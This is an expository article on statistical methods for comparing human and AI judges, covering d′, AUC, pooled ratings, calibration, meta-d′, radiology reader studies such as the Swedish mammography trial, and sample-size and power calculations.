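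The results still don't establish that Claude Opus 4.6 is the better judge. It scored .69 with its worst prompt, well below people's .82, and an evaluator who picked the best of five prompts after seeing the scores would give the model an unfair advantage. Laubrock cites the .82 only as a check that the messages had the right labels. Its meaning depends on whether it is the average of individual scores or the score of ratings averaged across people.

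Laubrock's main experiment, on small open models, contains a similar case. Two base models answered "False" to almost every negated statement, such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China", so their yes-or-no accuracy would have been close to 50%. But the probabilities behind the answers gave one model a d′ of 0.80 and the other a d′ of −0.88. The first tended to give "True" a higher probability for true statements than for false ones, while the second tended to do the opposite.

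### Seventeen people against one detector

Hasan, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Deepfake Synthesis vs. Detection*, used AUC for both people and programs, but they pooled the human ratings. They compared 271 online workers with ten programs that detect deepfakes, here meaning videos in which software has generated or altered a face. Each worker watched 20 silent five-second clips from a set of 320 and rated each one on a five-point scale from "definitely computer generated" to "definitely taken by camera". The researchers converted the ratings to numbers between 0 and 1 and averaged them for each clip.

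The averaged ratings had a mean AUC of .93 across seven kinds of deepfake. UCF, the best program on this measure, had .72. Hasan and colleagues concluded that people outperform automated detectors.

However, each program rated a clip once, while the 271 people supplied 5,420 ratings, or about 17 per clip. Averaging cancels much of the random variation in individual judgments. If n judges are equally good and their errors are independent, the average evidence for real and fake clips stays the same distance apart, but its standard deviation shrinks by a factor of √n. The d′ of the average is therefore

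pooled d′ = d′ × √n

A person with a d′ of 0.5 is a weak judge, with an AUC of .64 and an accuracy of about 60%. Averaging the ratings of 17 such people raises d′ to 2.06 and the AUC to .93. Such judges could therefore have produced the human result, even though each one alone would have done worse than UCF.

In reality the gain must be smaller, because people share some of their errors. A convincing deepfake fools many viewers at once, and a badly lit real clip can look artificial to most of them. Averaging can't remove an error that everyone makes. If r is the correlation between two judges' errors, then

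pooled d′ = d′ × √[n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r)]

The table applies this to 17 judges. The middle column starts from people with a d′ of 0.5. The last column works backwards from the AUC of .93 that Hasan and colleagues found.

| Correlation between judges' errors | Pooled AUC if each judge has a d′ of 0.5 | One judge's AUC if the pooled AUC is .93 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | .93 | .64 |
| .1 | .82 | .72 |
| .3 | .73 | .81 |

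Adding more judges doesn't solve this problem. With a correlation of .1, even an unlimited number of judges, each with a d′ of 0.5, would reach an AUC of only .87.

A typical participant could therefore have been worse than UCF, equal to it or clearly better, depending on how much participants' mistakes overlapped. The study supports the claim that about 17 people together beat any one of these programs on these clips, but not that a single person does.

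### A criterion that is too large to be true

The same study reports a d′ of 7.01 and a criterion of 2.86 for people, which Hasan and colleagues interpret as excellent discrimination and a cautious bias. Neither figure can be right, because putting them back into the formulas gives a false-alarm rate of about one in ten billion, which nobody could measure with 40 real clips.

The likely explanation is that the averaged ratings produced no false alarms. Since z(0) is minus infinity, the calculation needs a small number in place of zero, and a value of about 0.0000000001 gives a z of −6.36, which matches the published results. The result for MesoNet, one of the programs, supports this explanation. MesoNet called every clip fake, so its hit rate and false-alarm rate were both 1, and its published criterion is −6.36.

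The results also list a precision (the share of "fake" verdicts that are right) of 92.5% and a recall (the hit rate) of 96.1% for people on one kind of deepfake, AniFaceDiff. But the d′ and criterion for those clips imply a hit rate of 92.5% and no false alarms. The figures seem to be shifted by one column, and the 96.1% is probably the F1 score, which combines precision and recall.

Adding half a trial to each count, as Hautus proposed, gives a d′ of about 2.9 and a criterion of about 0.8. This criterion still shows a bias towards answering "real", but one of ordinary size. The AUC of .93 implies a lower d′, about 2.1. The two estimates could differ because deepfakes vary more than real clips, which inflates the d′ calculated from the counts when the criterion is strict.

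Even the corrected criterion describes the averaged ratings, not the people who gave them. If each person independently called 30% of the real clips fake, a majority of 17 people would be wrong about only 4% of those clips. A group can therefore look very cautious even though its members often raise false alarms.

MesoNet also shows how much the choice of measure matters for programs. Because it labelled every clip fake, its accuracy was 50% and its d′ was zero on every kind of deepfake. Yet its scores had an AUC of .83 on clips made with the tool HyperReenact, so they largely separated real clips from fake ones, but the cut-off was in the wrong place. On most other kinds of deepfake the AUC was below .5, so a better cut-off would have helped with only some kinds.

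### Judgments scored one at a time

Müller and Choong (2026) reached the opposite conclusion with audio in *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*. In their online game, 1,768 people listened to one clip at a time and decided whether the speech was real or synthetic. The researchers scored each of the 35,532 judgments separately. People were right 68.7% of the time, and the researchers' own detector was right 94.5% of the time.

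This comparison uses the same measure for people and the detector and doesn't pool people's answers, though pooling could have changed the result. People recognised 71.2% of the fake clips and 64.1% of the real ones, which gives a d′ of about 0.92. An average over 17 independent judges with that ability would have a d′ of 3.8 and an accuracy of 97%, better than the detector. If their errors were instead correlated at .1, accuracy would be 88% and the detector would still be more accurate. The contrast between the two studies is therefore weak evidence that people are better at judging faces than voices.

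An evaluator also can't fill the gap with individual scores from other research, because they vary too much. Müller and Choong cite a meta-analysis of 56 deepfake studies in which people were right only 55.5% of the time. But *What I See is What I Hear* (Pasternak, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) tested 80 people in person on videos with sound, and the hearing participants judged 88.0% of the clips correctly. Deaf or hard-of-hearing participants were right 76.4% of the time, mainly because they more often mistook real clips for fakes (29.7% against 11.2%).

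Accuracy scores can also hide a drop in people's ability to tell fake from real. Müller and Choong compared their results with a similar game from 2021. Accuracy on fake clips had hardly changed, from 72.9% to 71.2%, while accuracy on real clips had dropped from 72.7% to 64.1%. They concluded that people had become more suspicious but no worse at hearing the signs of synthesis. Under signal detection theory, however, people who had only become more suspicious would have caught about 80% of the fakes. Instead, d′ fell from 1.21 to 0.92 and the criterion moved slightly towards "fake", from 0 to −0.10, so the fakes had become harder to tell from real speech. This is to be expected, since the newer game used 138 speech systems, many of them far better than the 13 in the older one.

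### Calibration doesn't measure detection

Calibration matters when someone has to act on a model's stated confidence, for example by checking only the low-confidence answers. Current models are mostly overconfident, and people tend to be too. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) tested eight models on two benchmarks, including *MMMU-Pro*, which has hard questions that combine text and images. On *MMMU-Pro*, confidence exceeded accuracy for all eight models, by 10.1 percentage points for the best calibrated, Claude Sonnet 5, and by 59.6 points for the worst.

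One study did give a person and the models the same questions, the same answer format and the same confidence scale. ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, wrote 200 multiple-choice questions, including some that nobody could answer without having been there, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. They scored everyone with the Brier score, which is the average of

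(stated probability − result)²

where the result is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better. This rule gives judges a reason to be honest, because they get the best expected score by stating the probability they believe.

The human baseline was a single volunteer, who had internet access and one minute per question. The volunteer's Brier score was 0.105, and the two best models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, both scored 0.103. The researchers suggest that frontier models can match or exceed the human baseline, but a difference of 0.002 from one person shows little about people in general.

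The Brier score, which the study treats as a pure measure of calibration, also depends on how often a judge is right and how well the judge's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. A judge who guesses among four options and always says "25%" is perfectly calibrated and has an expected score of 0.1875. A judge who is right 70% of the time and always says "70%" is also perfectly calibrated, but has a worse expected score of 0.21. The volunteer answered 70.5% of the questions correctly and Gemini 82.7%, but their Brier scores were almost the same.

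A common alternative is expected calibration error. Researchers sort answers into bands by stated confidence, find the gap between confidence and accuracy in each band, and average the gaps. This measure has the opposite weakness, because it leaves out ability. *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026) points out that two models with the same calibration error can differ both in how well they do the task and how well they recognise their own mistakes.

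### Knowing when an answer is wrong

Metacognitive sensitivity is the ability to recognise one's own mistakes. Servajean and Servajean (2026), in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, show how it differs from calibration by describing a judge who is always 100% sure of right answers and 99% sure of wrong ones. The judge's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones perfectly, but it is badly calibrated because every answer given with 99% confidence is wrong.

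Many researchers measure this ability with a second kind of AUC, the chance that a random right answer has a higher confidence rating than a random wrong one. It isn't interchangeable with the AUC used so far, which compares AI-written messages with human-written ones. The relation between the two is simple for an unbiased judge whose confidence reflects all the evidence. We can take a random AI-written message and a random human-written one, and call the judge's accuracy A.

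With probability A², the judge is right about both messages, and the AI-written one must then have the higher AI rating. With probability (1 − A)², the judge is wrong about both, and the order must be wrong. In the remaining cases the judge gives both messages the same answer, so one answer is right and the other wrong. The order is then correct only if the right answer is the more confident one. So

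AUC = A² + 2A(1 − A) × (confidence AUC)

A judge with a d′ of 1.68 has an A of .80 and an AUC of .88, which makes the confidence AUC .76. An evaluator who compared this judge's AUC with the confidence AUC of an equally able judge would wrongly conclude that their abilities differed greatly.

Confidence AUC also rises with ability at the task. Among judges who use all their evidence, one with a d′ of 1 has a confidence AUC of .66 and one with a d′ of 3 has .90. The second judge scores higher because its evidence is clearer, even though both are equally good at using their evidence to judge their own answers.

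Meta-d′ corrects for this. It is the d′ that an ideal judge would need in order to produce the observed confidence ratings. Because it is in the same units as d′, researchers can divide one by the other:

M-ratio = meta-d′ ÷ d′

An M-ratio of 1 means that the confidence ratings reflect all the evidence behind the answers. A ratio of 0.7 means that they reflect only some of it. The ratio can exceed 1 if the judge gains more information between answering and rating.

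Servajean and Servajean tested GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508 on three tasks. The models decided whether a sentence was positive or negative, whether it came from speech or writing, and whether someone had deleted a "the" from it. They rated their confidence in each answer from 1 to 5. The table gives DeepSeek's results.

| Task | d′ | meta-d′ | M-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive or negative | 3.24 | 2.25 | 0.69 |
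| Speech or writing | 2.52 | 1.65 | 0.65 |
| Missing "the" | 1.26 | 0.89 | 0.71 |

DeepSeek's meta-d′ was two and a half times as high on the first task as on the third, but its M-ratios were almost the same. Its confidence was more informative on the first task because that task was easier. The best judge also doesn't always have the best insight into its own answers. On speech and writing, DeepSeek had the highest d′ of the three models and the lowest M-ratio, while GPT-5 had a d′ of 2.31 and an M-ratio of 0.87.

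The method has limits that matter for human baselines. It applies only to tasks with two possible answers, and the standard version assumes equal variance. Recent work has cast doubt on whether the M-ratio is independent of d′ and of a general tendency towards high or low confidence. Servajean and Servajean used at least 10,000 sentences for each estimate, far more than one person could judge, although their statistical model can also be used with sparser data.

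*Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models* (2025) cites work in which people and models did the same task and had similar metacognitive sensitivity, meaning their confidence ratings separated right answers from wrong ones about equally well. This doesn't show that they were equally good at using their evidence to rate confidence unless they were also equally good at the task. An evaluator who wants to know whether people or models detect AI-written text better needs d′ or AUC for the detection task itself, because M-ratio measures metacognitive sensitivity relative to task performance, and a weak judge can have an M-ratio of 1.

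### Matching the scale, the scoring and the pooling

A fair comparison starts with asking people and models the same question on the same scale, such as "How likely is it that an AI wrote this message, from 0 to 100?" Evaluators can also ask for a yes-or-no answer to measure the criterion. Doctors rate scans in a similar way in many medical imaging studies.

The choice of confidence scale can favour one side. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) asked six models to rate their confidence from 0 to 100, and each model's three most common ratings made up at least 78% of its responses. Gemini 3.1 Pro rated its confidence at 100 on 68% of questions but was right on only 79% of those, and identical ratings can't separate right answers from wrong ones. Changing the scale to 0–20 raised the M-ratio of every model, for example from 0.82 to 0.89 for LLaMA-4-Maverick, while a scale from 60 to 100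 lowered it.

Dai and Wang used a simplified form of meta-d′, so their values aren't comparable with those of Servajean and Servajean, but the direction of the effect was consistent. The design of a scale also affects how people respond, so evaluators should try more than one scale on both people and models, choose one before the main test, and use it for both.

The model and the people also have to be scored the same way. If the people gave only yes-or-no answers, the evaluator should collect yes-or-no answers from the model too and calculate d′ for both. Converting the model's AUC into an accuracy isn't a full substitute, because the result is the accuracy the model would have at a neutral criterion, while the people's accuracy includes the effect of any bias they had toward yes or no.

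Finally, human and model ratings should be pooled to the same degree. To compare a model with a typical person, evaluators should calculate an AUC for each person and average the results, which requires each person to judge enough items of both kinds. In the study by Hasan and colleagues, only one clip in eight was real, so someone who watched 20 clips would have seen two or three real ones on average, too few for a useful individual score.

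The evaluator can still estimate one judge's performance from such data by drawing one rating at random for each clip, calculating the AUC, repeating this many times and averaging the results. The estimate will be slightly too low because it mixes people who use the scale differently, but it removes the advantage of averaging ratings across judges.

To test whether a group of people beats AI, the evaluator can keep the averaged human ratings and pool the AI ratings too. Hasan and colleagues could have averaged the scores of their ten detectors after putting them on a common scale. Averaging 17 runs of one model is less comparable to averaging the ratings of 17 people. The runs would probably share most of their errors, and might be identical at a temperature of zero, so averaging them would add little.

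## Reader studies in medicine

Radiologists dealt with disagreement between human judges long before AI, and the design they settled on avoids several of the faults described so far. In a multi-reader, multi-case study, several doctors judge the same scans, and the researchers know from biopsies or follow-up which patients were ill. *Exploration of Analysis Methods for Diagnostic Imaging Tests* lists the usual precautions. The doctors don't know who is ill or how common illness is in the set. They see the cases in random order, and if they read a case twice, the researchers often wait at least a month between readings to reduce the chance that they remember it. In a fully crossed study, every doctor reads every case, so no doctor gets an easier set. A split-plot study reduces each doctor's work by giving different batches of cases to different groups of doctors.

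The analysis treats both the doctors and the cases as samples. A hospital considering buying an AI system wants to know how it will perform with the hospital's own doctors and patients, who weren't in the study, so the margin of error has to allow for differences in both groups. *Regulatory considerations for medical imaging AI/ML devices in the United States* describes several statistical methods that do this. It adds that the US Food and Drug Administration generally requires a reader study when a clinician has to interpret a device's output.

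Medicine adopted this design after simpler measures proved misleading. Metz (2006) explains in *Receiver Operating Characteristic Analysis* that researchers reported the percentage of correct diagnoses for many years. But if 1% of the people screened have a disease, a test that labels everyone healthy is 99% accurate. Researchers then began to report the hit rate and the false-alarm rate separately. Both rates still depend on the radiologist's criterion for recommending a biopsy, as well as on skill. A radiologist who recommends one at the slightest sign of abnormality finds more cancers than an equally skilled colleague, but also sends more healthy women for biopsies.

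Doctors also differ greatly in accuracy. A study of 123 radiologists and 35,895 mammograms, summarized in OBG Management (2008), found hit rates from 27% to 100% and false-alarm rates from 0% to 16%. Some of this spread must be due to chance, since the radiologists read fewer than 300 mammograms each on average and most of the women presumably didn't have cancer. Even so, a comparison between an algorithm and one or two doctors could go either way, depending on whom the researchers recruited.

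### A curve for the algorithm and a point for each doctor

An algorithm gives each scan a score, so researchers can vary the cut-off and draw a full ROC curve. A doctor who only decides whether a patient needs a biopsy has one hit rate and one false-alarm rate, which make a single point on the same graph. If that point lies below the curve, the algorithm can be set to find more cancers than the doctor at the same false-alarm rate, and if it lies above, the algorithm finds fewer.

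Esteva and colleagues used this method in a study of skin cancer, in which 22 dermatologists decided whether skin lesions needed a biopsy. They wrote that their neural network outperformed any dermatologist whose point fell below its curve. That is a fair reading of the graph, and it doesn't confuse AUC with accuracy. But the curve shows the algorithm's performance at every possible cut-off, while each dermatologist had to choose a criterion without knowing the results. A hospital using the algorithm would also have to choose a cut-off in advance, and might choose a poor one.

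### Why the "average doctor" looks worse than the doctors

Esteva and colleagues averaged the 22 dermatologists' hit rates and false-alarm rates, then plotted the two averages as a single point representing the average dermatologist. That point fell below the network's curve. Oakden-Rayner and Palmer (2020), in *Docs are ROCs*, cite a systematic review that found this kind of averaging, or measures derived from it, in at least 70% of publications comparing people with medical AI.

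The method is unfair to the doctors. Suppose three doctors are equally good at spotting cancer, with a d′ of 2, but one is strict, one moderate and one lax.

| | False alarms per 100 healthy patients | Cancers found per 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Strict doctor | 2 | 48 |
| Moderate doctor | 10 | 76 |
| Lax doctor | 30 | 93 |
| Average of the three | 14 | 72 |
| Algorithm with a d′ of 2 | 14 | 82 |
| Algorithm with a d′ of 1.8 | 14 | 76 |

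All three doctors are on the same ROC curve, but their average is well below it because the curve flattens as the criterion gets laxer. The moderate doctor finds 28 more cancers than the strict one and raises 8 more false alarms, while the lax doctor finds only 17 more cancers than the moderate one and raises 20 more false alarms. The lax doctor therefore increases the average number of false alarms a lot and the average number of cancers found only a little.

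An algorithm exactly as good as the doctors would appear to find ten more cancers in every hundred than the average doctor. The weaker algorithm in the last row would appear to find four more. Yet if it were set to each doctor's own false-alarm rate, it would find fewer cancers than that doctor: 40 against the strict doctor's 48, 70 against the moderate doctor's 76, and 90 against the lax doctor's 93. Averaging the doctors' accuracies has the same flaw, because the average accuracy is the accuracy at the average point.

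### Fairer ways to combine doctors

The simplest remedy is to match the algorithm to each doctor's false-alarm rate in turn, as above, and average the differences in hit rate. Another option is to compare hit rates at a single preset false-alarm rate, but Metz points out that doctors usually can't agree on the rate.

Researchers can also have each doctor rate how likely disease is, calculate each doctor's AUC from the ratings, and average the AUCs. In the example, each doctor has an AUC of .92, so the average is also .92, however strict or lax the doctors are. *Artificial intelligence–assisted breast ultrasound*, a recent reader study, collected both a rating and a yes-or-no recall decision for every case and analysed the two separately.

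In a blog post also called *Docs are ROCs*, the radiologist Oakden-Rayner objects to confidence ratings because doctors outside mammography rarely put a number on their confidence. They decide whether to treat or biopsy. When researchers make them give ratings, their answers tend to cluster at the two ends of the scale, and the unfamiliar task may itself change how they perform. One review found that all 51 imaging studies it covered had used such ratings, including 31 on tasks where doctors don't use them in practice.

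Oakden-Rayner and Palmer instead borrow a method from meta-analysis, the statistical pooling of separate studies. Researchers who pool studies of a diagnostic test fit a summary ROC curve through the studies' points, and the same software can fit one through the points of individual doctors. The method requires only each doctor's counts of hits, misses, false alarms and correct rejections. The recommended "random-effects" version also allows for other differences between doctors, such as having read different cases.

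Applied to the skin cancer study, this method gave the dermatologists a summary curve with an AUC of .97 (95% confidence interval .96 to .98), compared with .94 for the neural network. The dermatologists now looked slightly better than the network, whereas their average point had made them look worse. Only four of the 22 dermatologists did worse than that supposed average.

I wouldn't treat the .97 as exact.

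Oakden-Rayner and Palmer read the dermatologists' results off a published graph. The area under the summary curve also depends partly on the curve's assumed shape, because it includes false-alarm rates at which no dermatologist worked. Doctors don't all share one curve. In the study of 123 radiologists, hit rates varied substantially even among those with similar false-alarm rates. Oakden-Rayner also concedes that summary curves still underestimate performance in some simulations.

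The method's other advantage is that its margin of error accounts for variation between radiologists. CheXNet, an AI system for finding pneumonia on chest X-rays, had a significantly better F1 score than the average of four radiologists. The average point was close to the summary curve, so averaging did little harm. But the original analysis ignored the variation between radiologists, which matters with only four of them. Their summary curve had an AUC of .73, with an interval from .66 to .83. CheXNet's AUC of .77 is well inside that interval, so the evidence that it beat radiologists in general was weak.

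### Mammography from 2020 to the Swedish trial

In 2020, McKinney and colleagues reported in *International evaluation of an AI system for breast cancer screening* that their system outperformed radiologists. Part of the evidence came from decisions that radiologists had made during real screening, with each radiologist reading a different set of mammograms. Oakden-Rayner and Palmer reanalysed these decisions and found that the point representing the radiologists' average performance fell below the entire confidence band of the curve summarising their performance. Only a few radiologists did worse than that average, and together they had read an even smaller share of the mammograms. The radiologists were therefore better than their average suggested, though this doesn't show that they were better than the AI.

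The results of later comparisons have depended on the setting. *ESR Essentials*, a set of recommendations from the European Society of Breast Imaging, cites a review in which AI had a pooled AUC of .87 in reader studies of standard mammograms, against .81 for people. AI and radiologists performed similarly when researchers compared AI with the decisions radiologists had made in ordinary screening. *Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway* also used decisions from ordinary screening. The first radiologist to read each mammogram had a false-alarm rate of 2.4%. With its cut-off set to give the same rate, the AI found 68.3% of the 1,254 cancers, and the first radiologist found 68.6%.

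Reader studies can favour the AI, because doctors often see only the images, without the patient's history or other tests, and the sets contain far more disease than doctors normally meet. Historical comparisons can favour the doctors, because most of the known cancers are ones that radiologists found. If the AI flags a tumour that every radiologist missed and that causes no symptoms during follow-up, the flag counts as a false alarm.

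A randomized trial avoids much of this by following what happens to patients. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reported the final results of a Swedish trial with almost 106,000 women. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram, as is standard in Sweden. In the other group, an AI system first gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9 and two read those scored 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*. The AI also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

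Screening found 80.5% of cancers with AI support and 73.8% without it. The false-alarm rate was 1.5% in both groups.

The first result is interpretable because the two groups had equal false-alarm rates. If the rate had been higher with AI, the radiologists using it might simply have been readier to call women back. Under the equal-variance model, the control group could have reached a hit rate of 80.5% just by relaxing its criterion, but its false-alarm rate would have risen from 1.5% to about 2.6%, or 11 more false alarms for every 1,000 healthy women. The AI group showed no such increase, so AI support seems to have improved the radiologists' ability to tell cancer from healthy tissue.

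The hit rate also needs careful interpretation, because nobody knows how many women really had cancer. The researchers counted the cancers found at screening and the "interval cancers" diagnosed afterwards, before the next screening or within two years. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports 82 interval cancers with AI support and 93 without. Given the hit rates, this means screening found about 338 cancers in the AI group and 262 in the control group. The AI group therefore had about 65 more known cancers in total, although random assignment should have made the true numbers about equal.

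Most of the higher hit rate thus comes from extra cancers found at screening, and much less from the fall in interval cancers. That fall, from 93 to 82, could be chance, although the trial met its main goal of showing that AI support wouldn't raise the interval cancer rate by 20% or more. Some of the extra cancers might never have caused harm, but an expert panel in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* thought a real benefit more likely, because most of them were small, invasive tumours that had not spread to the lymph nodes.

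The trial compared radiologists who had AI with radiologists who didn't. It can't show whether the AI alone would have done better than the radiologists alone, or better than the radiologists with AI. *A theory of ROC analysis of rule-out and rule-in diagnostics* (2026) illustrates that these are separate questions, using data from one radiologist. In its calculations, the AI decides the clearest cases and leaves the rest to the radiologist. This combination did better than the radiologist alone but worse than the AI alone. With a weaker AI or a stronger radiologist, the order could be different.

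### Physicians without their usual tools

Language models have made it possible to compare AI with doctors on whole diagnoses, where the doctor has to decide what to ask and which tests to order. In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025) built such a test at Microsoft from 304 difficult cases published in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The judge starts with two or three sentences about a patient. A language model with the full case file then answers the judge's questions and supplies only the test results the judge requests. If the file doesn't contain a result, the model generates a plausible one, so that a missing result doesn't reveal that the judge is on the wrong track.

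Twenty-one American and British physicians, with a median of 12 years' experience, tried the 56 most recent cases. They were right 19.9% of the time on average, and the best physician was right 41% of the time. OpenAI's o3, since overtaken, was right 78.6% of the time on all 304 cases with a very simple prompt. The most accurate version of Microsoft's own system, which has o3 simulate a panel of five doctors, reached 85.5%. The different case sets don't explain the gap, because the AI systems tended to do better on the 56 recent cases than on the full set. The simulated panel doesn't explain it either, because o3 had almost the same lead without it.

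The physicians and the AI used the same procedure, and o3 graded everyone's diagnoses, including its own, against the same rubric. Doctors at Microsoft checked 112 of these grades and disagreed with five, four of which they thought too strict. But the physicians who took the test could not use search engines, language models or any other online source of medical information. Nori and colleagues say they set this rule because physicians could have found the published answers online or seen hints in the AI-generated summaries that search engines now show, and because they wanted to measure what physicians could do by themselves.

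Those are good reasons for blocking the answers, but the ban also blocked ordinary reference works. A physician who suspects a rare disease would normally look it up. The models couldn't search either, but they had already absorbed a great deal of medical writing in training, so the ban probably disadvantaged the physicians more. The study therefore supports the claim that o3 beat these physicians when they worked from memory, but it didn't test how much of the gap would remain if they had their usual tools. Researchers could test this by using unpublished cases, or by giving physicians an offline medical library that doesn't include the cases.

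The choice of physicians also matters. Seventeen worked in primary care and four were hospital generalists, who in practice might refer such patients to specialists. Nori and colleagues ask whether AI should be compared with an individual physician or a whole hospital team, but their study can't answer that question. The researchers set no time limit but asked the physicians to complete as many cases as they could, and the physicians spent only about 12 minutes on each.

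Every patient in Nori and colleagues' test had a disease interesting enough to publish. None was healthy or had a harmless complaint, so the test could not measure false alarms. A system that diagnoses rare diseases too readily would not be penalized on these cases, but in an ordinary clinic it could send many healthy people for expensive and risky tests.

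## Statistical evidence: how many trials, items and people are needed

In the worked example, the model had a d′ of 2.18 and the person 1.68, each measured on 200 messages. A different set of 200 messages would have given different values, so an evaluator needs to know how much d′ would vary between sets before saying which judge discriminates better.

### The margin of error of d′

A hit rate is a proportion, so its variance over repeated tests is H(1 − H) divided by the number of target trials. The function z then stretches small differences in the rate, most of all near 0 and 1. Gourevitch and Galanter (1967), in *A significance test for one parameter isosensitivity functions*, allowed for this stretching and added the uncertainty from the false-alarm rate:

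variance of d′ ≈ H(1 − H) ÷ [n₁ × φ(z(H))²] + F(1 − F) ÷ [n₀ × φ(z(F))²]

Here n₁ is the number of target trials, n₀ is the number of non-target trials, and φ(x) is the height of the standard normal curve at x. The standard error is the square root of the variance. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate. If the study were repeated 100 times, about 95 of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true value.

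Suppose a judge has a hit rate of .80 and a false-alarm rate of .20 on 25 trials of each kind. The height of the curve at 0.84 is 0.28, so each half of the formula is .16 ÷ (25 × .0784), or about .082. The variance is .163, the standard error is 0.40, and d′ is 1.68 ± 0.79. At a neutral criterion, that range corresponds to accuracies from a mediocre 67% to a good 89%. With 200 trials of each kind, d′ is 1.68 ± 0.28, which corresponds to accuracies from 76% to 84%.

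With the worked example's 100 messages of each kind, the margin of error on d′ is ± 0.40 for the person and ± 0.62 for the model. The model's margin is wider because its hit rate of .98 reflects only two misses. With one miss its d′ would have been 2.45, and with four it would have been 1.88. If the two judges' errors are independent, the model's lead in d′ is 0.50 ± 0.73, so the data don't establish that the model discriminates better. The person's lead in accuracy is also inconclusive, at 3.5 percentage points with a margin of about eight.

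The approximation is poor when the counts are tiny, as in Zhao and colleagues' study, which averaged d′ values that were each based on only four trials of each kind. An alternative is the bootstrap, in which the evaluator repeatedly draws a new set of items at random from the original set, allowing repeats, and recalculates d′ with the Hautus correction. After a few thousand rounds, the middle 95% of the results is the interval. The bootstrap also needs a reasonable number of items, since resampling can't add kinds of message that were never in the set.

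### Trials needed to detect a difference

Power is the chance that a study will find a statistically significant difference when a difference of a given size really exists. Researchers often aim for 80%. For a comparison of two judges with a two-sided 5% test, the number of trials of each kind that each judge needs is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (v₁ + v₂) ÷ δ²

where δ is the difference in d′ that the evaluator wants to detect, and v₁ and v₂ are the two variances from the formula above with one trial of each kind. In the worked example, v is 4.08 for the person and 9.94 for the model. Detecting a difference of 0.50 therefore takes about 440 AI-written and 440 human-written messages, more than four times as many as the evaluators had. If the model had the same d′ and a neutral criterion, its v would be only 4.90 and about 280 of each would be enough. So a strong response bias makes d′ harder to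 measure.

The next table assumes that one judge has a d′ of 1.68 and the other a higher one, both with neutral criteria.

| Difference in d′ | Accuracies | Trials of each kind, per judge |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 80% and 91% | 80 |
| 0.5 | 80% and 86% | 280 |
| 0.2 | 80% and 83% | 1,700 |
| 0.1 | 80% and 81% | 6,500 |

Halving the difference to be detected roughly quadruples the number of judgments needed. Few people will judge 3,400 messages, so a study with one participant can't realistically detect a difference of 0.2. Simple accuracy scores need large samples too. TASTE, a test by Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) of how well models compare AI safety proposals, has 92 pairs. With that many pairs, a score of 60% has a margin of error of ten points either way.

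Giving both judges the same items reduces the number of items needed, because a hard item tends to lower both scores, which partly cancels out in the difference between them. If the judges' results have equal variances and correlate at r, the variance of the difference is 1 − r times what it would be with separate items. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) asked whether people and OpenAI's GPT-5-mini could do better together than either alone on questions about science, long texts, factual claims and deceptive AI behaviour. Of the 952 test questions, the model and the majority of participants were both right on 390, only the model on 266, only the majority on 85, and neither on 211. These results correlate at .28, so with shared questions each judge would need to answer a little over a quarter fewer than with separate sets.

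The same study ended up with fewer questions than it had planned for. Xu and colleagues first simulated the experiment using effect sizes from earlier work. They found that 250 questions would give 90% power to compare people with AI, but that 1,500 were needed to compare AI with a hybrid that hands some questions to people. They collected 1,886, but dropped 300 because the model got almost all of them right and used 634 to set the rules for handing over questions, which left 952 for the test. The hybrid scored 69.3% and the AI 68.9%, a difference of about four questions. Xu and colleagues estimated their power to detect an effect this small at 5.4%, barely above the 5% chance of a false positive when there is no effect. The result shows only that any gain from this method was probably small, not that combining people and AI is useless.

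### Items are a sample too

All these calculations assume that trials are independent, but when 20 people each judge 100 messages, the 2,000 trials are not, because each person contributes 100 of them and each message 20. Herbert Clark described the resulting mistake in *The Language-as-Fixed-Effect Fallacy* (1973). Language researchers would test a few dozen words on a sample of people, allow statistically for differences between the people, and then draw conclusions about words in general, as if they had tested the whole language. Clark argued that they should treat both the people and the words as samples, as reader studies in medicine do with doctors and cases.

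When every person judges every item, the variance of the average accuracy is approximately

σ_P² ÷ P + σ_I² ÷ I + σ_R² ÷ (P × I)

P is the number of people and I is the number of items. The three σ terms are the spread of ability between people, the spread of difficulty between items, and all remaining variation. Adding people shrinks the first and third terms but not the second.

Suppose people are right 75% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points between people and 20 between items. These figures are invented, but the pattern doesn't depend on them. Each design in the table has 2,000 trials.

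| People | Items | 95% margin, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 100 | ± 6 |
| 200 | 10 | ± 13 |
| 1,000 | 2 | ± 28 |
| 2 | 1,000 | ± 14 |

An evaluator who treated the 2,000 trials as independent would report ± 2 in every row.

The extreme case is an experiment that uses only one item of each kind. Wells and Windschitl (1999) criticised this design in *Stimulus Sampling and Social Psychological Experimentation*. If experimenters use one man and one woman to find out whether people treat the sexes differently, the two will also differ in other ways, such as height, voice and charm, and any of these could cause the result. Repeating the experiment with the same two people will reproduce the result without revealing the cause. An experiment in which 500 people all judge the same AI-written email has a similar weakness. One item is enough only when the claim is about that item, such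 as whether readers of a particular phishing message would click its link.

*Statistical Power and Optimal Design in Experiments in Which Samples of Participants Respond to Samples of Stimuli* (Westfall, Kenny and Judd, 2014) shows that with a fixed set of items, power usually stays below 100% even with an unlimited number of participants. For example, suppose a model is ten points more accurate than people on average, but its lead varies between items with a standard deviation of 30 points. With 20 items, an evaluator would have at most about a 32% chance of detecting the lead, however many people took part. The maximum is about 65% with 50 items and 92% with 100.

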